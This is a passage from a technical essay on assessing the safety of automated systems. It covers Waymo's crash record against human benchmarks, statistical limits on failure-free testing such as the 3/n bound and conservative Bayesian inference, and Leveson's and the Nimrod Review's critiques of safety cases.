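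The driving test is an imperfect comparison. It can be short because examiners can assume that a learner who notices pedestrians will also notice one dressed as a bear. Nobody can assume this of a neural network, but hundreds of millions of miles of driving include many of the unusual events that an examiner has to assume a learner can handle.

Delaying deployment can also do harm. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, compares Waymo's results to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. He notes that over 39,000 Americans died in motor vehicle crashes in one year. When its fleet was driving over four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that rate, keeping the fleet off the road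 for a year would have meant about 46 more such crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

### Positive risk balance

The usual name for this standard is positive risk balance, the requirement that a system do less harm overall than what it replaces. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links its growing popularity to recommendations that the German Ethics Commission made in June 2017. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) writes it as an inequality for each level of injury x:

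k × λ(x, system) < λ(x, human),

where λ is the average rate of injuries at that level and k sets a safety margin. In one example, human drivers cause 150 injuries of the second level or worse in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With k set to 2, the automated system would have to stay below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸. Checking each level separately matters because a system could prevent a thousand bruises, cause ten extra deaths and still reduce the total number of injuries.

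The choice of human baseline matters as much as the margin. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises an industry white paper that uses the average human driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the baseline as a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver, which is harder to beat because new cars have better brakes and warning systems. The UN rules use a competent and careful driver.

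*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* also criticises the white paper for not making clear how positive risk balance relates to its definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk. A fleet can have a positive risk balance and still pose unreasonable risk. For example, if it causes half as many injuries as human drivers but a cheap software change would prevent half of those, the balance is positive, but the remaining risk is hard to call reasonable.

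### What Waymo's record shows

Three analyses cover different stretches of the record. The newest is Waymo's own, which Loupia (2026) reported in September in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses mostly the same data but also matches the human benchmark by hour and day. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted that study after peer review, according to Awan (2026) in *Waymo research*. The third analysis, *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), comes from outside the company, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

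| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo's rate against human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% lower (85% to 99%) |
| | | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% lower (77% to 85%) |
| | | Any injury | 82% lower (79% to 85%) |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Serious injury or death | 90% lower (78% to 100%) |
| | | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% lower (80% to 93%) |
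| | | Any injury | 82% lower (77% to 88%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Any crash worth reporting to police | 68% lower (60% to 75%) |
| | | Non-fatal injury | 81% lower (68% to 89%) |

The intervals in the first three rows are approximate. They are based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, assuming the human benchmark is exact. Those counts are about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, and about 183 crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had 1,024. A few more serious-injury crashes would noticeably change the first row but still leave Waymo far below the human rate.

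Deaths are too rare to compare separately, so Waymo counts them together with serious injuries.

Insurance claims give similar results without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent car models with modern driver assistance, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer, so having newer cars explains very little of its advantage.

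### How the human benchmark works and where it can mislead

No database records every human crash, so researchers have to estimate what people would have done over the same miles. Waymo builds its benchmark in four steps:

1. It counts the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It divides this count by the miles that people drove there.
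3. It raises the rate for injury crashes, because a national study found that about 32% of them never reach the police.
4. It gives each part of a city a weight that reflects how much Waymo drives there.

The choice of unit can distort the comparison even before any of these adjustments. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company counts its own cars, so its rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers. In the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes. Using the crash rate would make a robotaxi look almost twice as dangerous as it is compared with human drivers.

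The correction for unreported crashes favours Waymo because it raises the benchmark Waymo is compared with from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which is 74% lower than even the uncorrected benchmark. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons use no correction.

Location makes a larger difference. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. They do 10% of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with a human benchmark of 4. Time of day also matters, since human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. and Waymo does a larger share of its driving then than people do. Scanlon and colleagues found that people driving at Waymo's places and times would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the overall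 population.

These choices can greatly change the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. They did not correct for unreported crashes, and their area included Oakland and other places around the bay, where Waymo did not operate. They also left out minor incidents, so their rate for Waymo was 0.31 instead of 0.67. Waymo's rate is clearly below the human benchmark by either method, but the reduction is 90% by Waymo's method and about 76% by theirs.

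American rules required robotaxi companies to report even trivial contacts, so Teoh and colleagues read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 incidents from all companies, 159 qualified or might have, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. The judgment is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis. The team was independent of Waymo, though it relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and two of its members had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff.

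Waymo's injury figures are lower partly because some of its cars had nobody inside to be hurt: 31 of the 64 were empty. Putting fewer people at risk is a real benefit, unless robotaxis add traffic, but it isn't evidence that the car drives well. Empty cars cannot explain most of the difference, though, because airbags deploy in them too, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

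When Waymo compares its crash record with that of human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases do not count untouched vehicles for human drivers either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes such a crash from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped for, and it stopped in the right lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The exclusion applies equally to robotaxis and human drivers, but if robotaxis stop in bad places more often than people do, the comparison misses that added danger.

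Waymo also chose where to drive. Its cities have little snow, and the comparisons leave out freeways. The results are evidence about those streets, and Teoh and colleagues warn that they may not hold for new locations or other companies. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that might have merited a police report in the same period, but without its mileage nobody can calculate a comparable rate. A company with poor results has a reason not to publish, so Waymo's record is weak evidence about the industry.

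### What a clinical trial would add

Slotkin's comparison with medicine makes the Waymo data seem stronger than they are in one respect. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatment by chance, so any other differences between the two groups are due to luck. Nobody assigns car journeys at random to Waymo or a human driver, so researchers have to adjust for place and time, and they can adjust only for what somebody has recorded.

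Studies of clinical AI can easily stop short of measuring patient outcomes. The developers of the AI Clinician, the sepsis system, counted dangerous recommendations in old records, and a later experiment tested whether physicians would stop a bad dose. Neither study measured whether the system helps patients live longer. A prospective trial would randomly assign patients or wards to care with or without the system and count deaths after 90 days, the same outcome used in the system's reward. The results would also reflect effects that a study of recommendations misses, such as doctors ignoring good advice or following bad advice when they are tired.

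A trial comparing an AI system for treating sepsis with ordinary care is feasible because deaths from sepsis are common. If 20% of patients die with ordinary care, a trial with about 6,000 patients in each group would have a good chance of detecting a fall to 18%. But the hospital would need reasons to believe the system was safe enough to try. Patients or their families could usually refuse to take part, whereas pedestrians who share a road with a robotaxi cannot.

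### Risk that an average conceals

Total harm can fall while harm to some groups rises. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore says that a credible risk target should consider the risk to vulnerable road users instead of relying on a national fatality rate.

The evidence is reassuring for the groups of road users that Waymo reports. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The evidence on cyclists was much less clear at 50 million miles, when Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo crashes with them. That rate was 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high, so it was too early to tell whether cyclists were at greater risk even as overall safety improved.

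Waymo's smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes. It had 88 with injuries, against 169 expected from human drivers, so they make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. In most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo, because Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rarely struck the vehicle in front. The published categories do not separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians, so a 93% improvement could hide a detector that was worse at recognising wheelchairs.

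The average human is also a debatable standard. Streetsblog NYC (2026) considers it far too low, and Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a service "safe". Waymo has compared its system in simulation with an attentive, unimpaired driver, but it cannot turn this into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads this association of state highway safety officials, takes the opposing view. He complains that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. He is right that perfection is the wrong test, but matching a sober and attentive driver is a much lower bar than perfection.

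### Why Waymo has a safety case as well

An operating record exists only after people have been exposed to the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* therefore addresses how a company can decide, before release, that its cars will achieve a positive risk balance, meaning that they will be safer than human drivers. Miles already driven support that decision only if the new software and the new city resemble the old ones, and an update can change the software enough that those miles no longer apply.

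Waymo says that it makes the claim that a release is "safe enough" in its safety case, and uses crash data to validate its decisions afterwards. Before a release, the company breaks down possible hazards by vehicle architecture, driving behaviour and operations, sets acceptance criteria and checks the evidence against them. It also uses simulation. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

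*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) explains how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until the cars are on the road, then compares them with what happens. Suppose a safety case predicts at most 0.3 airbag crashes per million miles, or 15 over 50 million miles. If there are 30, something in the safety case is probably wrong, even though the fleet's rate is far below the human rate of 1.61 per million. Checking only for a positive risk balance would miss the problem, because the fleet would still pass.

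Using operating results alongside a safety case is better than what either side of the debate usually proposes. Results can reveal flaws in the safety case, which is still needed for the first miles in a new city, where there are no results yet. The company with the best record used a safety case to decide when to release its cars, which weakens the claim that the record makes a safety case unnecessary.

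### Careless acts by a safe fleet

Crash rates cannot identify a careless act, and a good record does not excuse one. A driver who has gone thirty years without a crash is still at fault for running a red light. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to Understanding AI, the company says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, faster than a person could have. But it was drop-off time, and a school zone with a 15 mph limit began 40 feet away, so a careful driver might already have slowed down. The crash counts as one injury in the data whether or not the car should have slowed down earlier.

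Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and most of the rest also began with someone else's mistake. These findings support the company's statistics. Where the Waymo did seem to contribute, it was usually by driving too cautiously. In Scottsdale, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

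In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Adkins argues that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". That is sound advice for deciding whether a fleet should operate at all. But we can learn little about other drivers from one human driver's lapse, whereas every car with the same software may repeat a mistake when the situation recurs. The Scottsdale crash barely changes an injury rate, but engineers can use it to identify a specific behaviour to correct across the whole fleet.

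## How much testing can show

Waymo could compare its injury rate with that of human drivers because its cars had already driven hundreds of millions of miles. Before a release, engineers have only test results, which often include no failures. The strength of a failure-free record as evidence depends mainly on its length, and the calculation is the same for a road test, a set of images or a year of service in a power station.

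### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, engineers usually look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure give a limit of one in 1,000. A system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all the trials without a failure. This is different from a 95% probability that the system's failure rate is below the limit.

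The formula also works for hours or miles. To support aviation's guide figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, they would still need about 340 years.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it lies below a limit, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

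If people die during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes a larger number:

| Deaths during the test | Limit on the rate after n miles | Miles needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 964 million |

A single death raises the required test mileage by more than half. If it happens during a planned test of 275 million miles, the company can claim only that its rate is below about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles.

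Even a fleet safer than human drivers can easily fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance, so it would have only a 22% chance of passing. A fleet ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four.

### Why the limit applies to all software

This calculation does not depend on how the system works inside, so it applies to hand-written programs as much as to neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why software needs such statistics. Software faults are systematic, but inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures look random from outside.

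Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait over a million years, on average, to see one copy fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli then examined whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its developers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. They concluded that statistical methods could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

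Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in a paper on validating ultra-high dependability. Bloomfield and Rushby take a useful rule from it: after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance of m more clean hours is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

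This is about one half when m equals n, and about 9% when m is ten times n. Littlewood and Strigini also expected that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would raise the level of reliability that engineers could justify, though not enough for the most demanding targets. Strigini (2021) concludes that assessors of self-driving cars need to consider everything they know before the driving starts, and that "even then, it may be very hard".

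Testing works well for less demanding targets. Running three thousand representative trials is practical for many products, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 may be good enough if a person checks the output or an error does little harm.

### Where learned components make it harder

The formula assumes that testers choose trials at random from the conditions of real use. Engineers call the distribution of those conditions the operational profile. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operational design domain lists conditions without giving their frequencies. It may allow rain, for instance, but testers also need to know how much of the driving will be in rain. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and that whatever decides whether each answer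 is right must be correct. They consider these requirements very demanding even for a target of one in 1,000.

Any software can be used in conditions that differ from its tests, but with a pedestrian detector nobody can say in advance which change in clothing, camera or weather will matter. Even a perfectly representative test may hide a serious weakness. The University of York gives the example of a system that is more likely to misclassify highway construction workers. Most miles of highway have no workers on them, so the weakness would hardly affect the overall error rate, but courts and the public would probably not tolerate it.

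Failures also come in clusters. Suppose a detector makes no errors in 30,000 video frames. If the frames are treated as independent, the upper limit on its error rate is one in 10,000. But if the frames come from 100 drives, and the detector tends to succeed or fail for a whole drive, the test is closer to 100 trials and the limit is 3%. For the same reason, a team that wants to show its car misses fewer than one stop sign in 1,000 needs about 3,000 different signs, however many frames it has of each. SMIRK's 208,884 test images, for example, showed only three different human figures.

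*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when assessors allow that results may be linked in this way, a few failures can eventually let confidence in a reliability claim approach certainty. This seems paradoxical, but presumably assessors can tell how strongly the results cluster only once some tests fail.

Developers also reuse test sets. Suppose they test 20 models, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the models' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Developers who choose the 20 models beforehand can correct for this by using 6/n instead of 3/n, which only doubles the size of the test. But if they study the failures and train a new model to avoid them, no simple correction works, and they need fresh test data.

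The bound applies only to the model that the team tested. After retraining, miles driven with the old model count only if someone can justify a link between the two versions.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. The starting belief is hard to choose, and when the tests contain no failures, a convenient but unjustified choice can determine the conclusion. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and then uses the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs.

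Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply CBI to self-driving cars. The assessor states a probability θ that the car's fatality rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The claim to support is that the rate is at most p, a less ambitious figure than ε. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and any other car has a rate just above p, where it is hardest to tell apart from an acceptable car. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

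θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Here p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is a hundredth of p. If θ is 0.9 and n is 69 million miles, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.99 and (1 − p)ⁿ is about 0.47. The confidence is then 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. The company needs only about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

The result depends heavily on θ:

| Belief before the test that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
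|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The figures for 10% and 90% come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two follow from the formula. In the last row, the assessor was already confident enough before the car had driven at all. CBI therefore reduces testing only to the extent that other evidence can replace it, and that evidence would have to be very strong to justify 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, and on how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be sound. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also finds that CBI could make the amount of testing feasible if the assessor already has relatively high confidence.

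A death during testing adds far more to the required miles under CBI than under the classical method. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below one in 10¹⁵ miles, because of hazards such as burst tyres. In the worst case, a car that met the goal would have a rate close to that floor, so a death is strong evidence that the car missed the goal. With θ at 0.9, one death raises the requirement under their general formula from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The classical method requires 435 million miles after one death.

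Assessors can also use CBI to apply evidence from one software version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the 69 million that the old version needed because the assessor had strong direct evidence about the old version but has only a comparison for the new one. Even 99% certainty would be hard to justify for a retrained network.

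An assessor who tries to be cautious can still be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that a starting belief that is the worst case for one question can give an overoptimistic answer to another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even a deliberately cautious use of coarse operational data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The paper describes a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, of which two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor cannot tell how many were missed dangers.

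### Simulation and its validity

Simulation seems to remove the shortage of test miles. By 2020, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on roads and simulated more than 10 billion. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated that fast testing could work for a system that makes few decisions. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at their target rate is 16 days. At ten inputs a second, as in flight control, the wait is over a million years. Companies can now run many simulations in parallel, so the amount of testing is a smaller obstacle than it was then.

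The larger obstacle is whether the simulated failures match the real ones. Engineers can divide the real failure rate into two parts:

real rate = rate of failures the simulator can reproduce + rate of failures it cannot.

Thirty billion simulated miles without a death could, at best, limit the first part to one death in 10 billion miles. They don't limit the second part, which might include deaths caused by a reflection that nobody modelled. Only real driving can limit that part, using the 3/n bound. After three million real miles without such a death, its limit is one death in a million miles, so the simulated miles have hardly lowered the limit on the total.

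A network may react differently to a realistic synthetic image than to the real scene, so realism alone does not establish validity. Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore propose judging synthetic data by whether it leads to the same estimate of risk as real data, though they present this only as a first step. Reconstructions of real events need similar care. If a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, someone has to work out whether there would have been a crash without the braking. Salako and Muhammad note that the answer depends on the model used, including its assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

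Simulation is more useful for finding faults, because a team can confirm a simulated failure on a test track. It can also support the prior confidence in a CBI calculation, as long as the assessor does not treat simulated miles as real ones.

### Scenario coverage

Instead of waiting for a child to run into the road, a team can stage the event many times with different speeds and lighting. The saving can be very large. Suppose this kind of event occurs in one of every 10,000 trips. If the car passes 3,000 randomly varied tests of it, the limit on its failure rate in such events is one in 1,000. Their contribution to the risk is then at most

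1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = one in 10 million trips.

Showing the same thing through ordinary driving would take about 30 million trips. But the calculation requires knowing how often the event occurs, and the staged versions must vary in the same way real ones do. It also leaves out every kind of event the team has not listed.

Many teams instead report coverage, the share of listed scenarios or parameter ranges they have tested. Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that even 100% coverage does not give an estimate of the remaining risk, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing. The percentage also depends on arbitrary choices. For example, a team that divides speed into bands of 10 km/h will reach full coverage sooner than one that uses bands of 1 km/h.

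Finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer either. An old study of large IBM systems found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of them prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing one bug that causes a failure every five years. Scenario tests may find many rare faults, whereas ordinary driving tends to reveal the common ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. Rare faults matter most for safety when their consequences are severe, and a simple count of failures doesn't measure severity.

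### Crashes and near misses as substitutes for deaths

Testing takes fewer miles when it measures more frequent events. Kalra and Paddock give human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, a company could show that its cars do no worse with about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) suggests using crashes as the main measure. From Kalra and Paddock's graph, he estimates that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year. He argues that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from being fatal, whoever is driving.

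This is reasonable if crashes remain about as severe as they are now. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. Suppose a self-driving fleet has half as many crashes, but one in 50 of them is fatal because the cars sometimes fail to brake at all. The fleet would cause 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles, 74% more than human drivers do. A company can partly check whether severity has changed by recording impact speeds and injuries as well as the number of crashes.

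Near misses are even more frequent, but their link to deaths is less certain. A car that often brakes late may have many near misses, while one that fails to detect pedestrians may have none before it hits someone. Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over, are also a weak measure because they depend on when the driver decides to step in. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning tests but not for making safety claims.

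### Arguments from architecture

A system that fails only when several of its channels fail together can still need as much testing as any other, because the channels may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli show how tempting it is to assume that they do. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails when any two fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. But the true rate of joint failure might be one in 100,000 hours, and a year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures. To rule out such a rate, testers would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system to its target.

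Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* uses a two-channel design that does not require measuring this dependence. One channel is very reliable, and the argument for the other builds on Littlewood and Rushby's work on the probability that a channel has no faults. Similarly, if engineers are 99% sure that a car's guard is fault-free, about 30,000 tests of the learned controller without a failure can support a joint failure rate of about one in a million. Testing alone would take about three million trials.

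### How each approach uses the limit

Engineers who extend existing standards convert the limit into a test target. An example in ISO 21448 compares how often an automatic emergency braking system brakes for no reason with how often people cause rear-end collisions. If people caused one such collision every two million miles (an invented figure), the car would have to drive about six million miles without a false braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed methods for reducing such field tests. Every method had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace field testing.

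They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which suggested that level 3 cars need about as much test driving as today's level 2 systems, in which a person supervises throughout. Calculating the test distance from the risk in the usual way would set an unachievable target for level 3 cars. A carmaker that follows the suggestion will therefore have to get much of its confidence in the car's safety from evidence other than test driving.

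Teams that use AMLAS, York's method for learned components, treat test results as evidence for one claim in a larger argument. They use the limit to work out how many independent cases they need, and in the argument about data they have to explain why those cases represent real use. Bloomfield and Rushby would rely less on testing as risks become more severe, combining it with some analysis for modest risks and relying mainly on analysis for severe ones. Where nobody can analyse the component well enough for that, as with most AI, they would rely mainly on guards.

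People who judge safety by operating results can accept a weak claim at first and strengthen it as miles accumulate. Waymo's 271 million miles are plenty for comparing injury rates. They also almost exactly match the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but they would be enough to judge the death rate only if there had been no fatal crashes and the software had stayed essentially the same.

A more careful approach is to introduce a system gradually, as aviation does. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. An assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no faults can use conservative Bayesian inference to predict roughly ten more failure-free hours for each one already observed. So a small fleet that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year needs about 10,000 hours of failure-free testing. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, objects to bootstrapping from tests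 and accumulated experience alone, but accepts it when there is justified confidence at the start. He also points out that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical if the initial risk is tolerable. A company with a learned driving system cannot claim that the system has no faults, so it would need another justification for the first year.

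## Whether a written safety argument justifies confidence

Tests and operating records rarely provide enough confidence by themselves, so engineers combine them with other evidence in a safety case. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued since 2011 that writing a safety case can raise people's confidence without making the system safer.

### Leveson's case against arguing for safety

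Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses the term "safety case" only for an argument about why a system is safe. She objects to asking people to make such an argument because the task invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and trust evidence for what one already believes. Suppose a manager asks a team to show that a syringe pump never gives an overdose. The team might run 200 tests at ordinary settings, find every dose correct and write up the result. If the manager had asked the team to make the pump give an overdose, it would have tried keys that register one press as several and sensors stuck on one reading.

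In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion of an article in that newspaper, Leveson (2014) adds that most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect, and that reviewers have the same bias as authors. Regulators also can't be experts in every kind of argument a company might offer. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they relied on probabilities that the companies calculated. He had no answer when she asked how regulators could tell whether those probabilities were reasonable.

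Leveson also objected that the United States had too few inspectors for safety cases to work offshore. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, but the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She expected that safety cases there would leave the industry without adequate oversight. She also reported that some American companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to escape existing rules on hazard analysis. Civil aviation and SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, have excellent safety records under prescriptive rules.

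Leveson wants engineers to spend their effort on finding out how a system could cause harm. Leveson, in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, proposes enforcing constraints on the behaviour of the whole system, where older methods mostly try to make components more reliable. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
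2. It draws a diagram of every controller, human or automatic, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives.
3. For each command, it asks when giving it would be dangerous, when withholding it would be, and what would happen if it came too early, too late or for the wrong length of time.
4. It looks for reasons why a controller might behave in that way, such as a false picture of the situation.

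In the Warsaw accident, the software dangerously withheld the spoilers on the runway because it treated the aircraft as still flying. Step 4 leads to this cause, which an analyst who looked only for broken parts could have missed because nothing had broken. The same questions apply to a car with a learned pedestrian detector, whose mistakes give the driving software false information about the road.

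STPA produces a list of dangers and their causes, but someone still has to decide whether the team has controlled them well enough to release the system. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, use the results of STPA to build the safety argument, so a team can use both. An analyst who believes that the system is safe may also do STPA carelessly, although its questions at least direct the analyst's attention towards danger.

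### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably escaped into a compartment and touched a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. Charles Haddon-Cave's The Nimrod Review, published in October 2009, found that the design had contained this danger for decades.

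The Nimrod fleet's safety case declared the aircraft acceptably safe to operate. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. But BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. The fire hazard around the duct was among these, and none of the three organisations noticed how serious it was.

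Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look hard for dangers and treated the safety case as a document to complete. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls this a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. It cites the review's finding that safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

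The review supports Leveson's warning about bias, but not abandoning safety cases. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having people who know the system produce them.

### Whether safety cases improve safety

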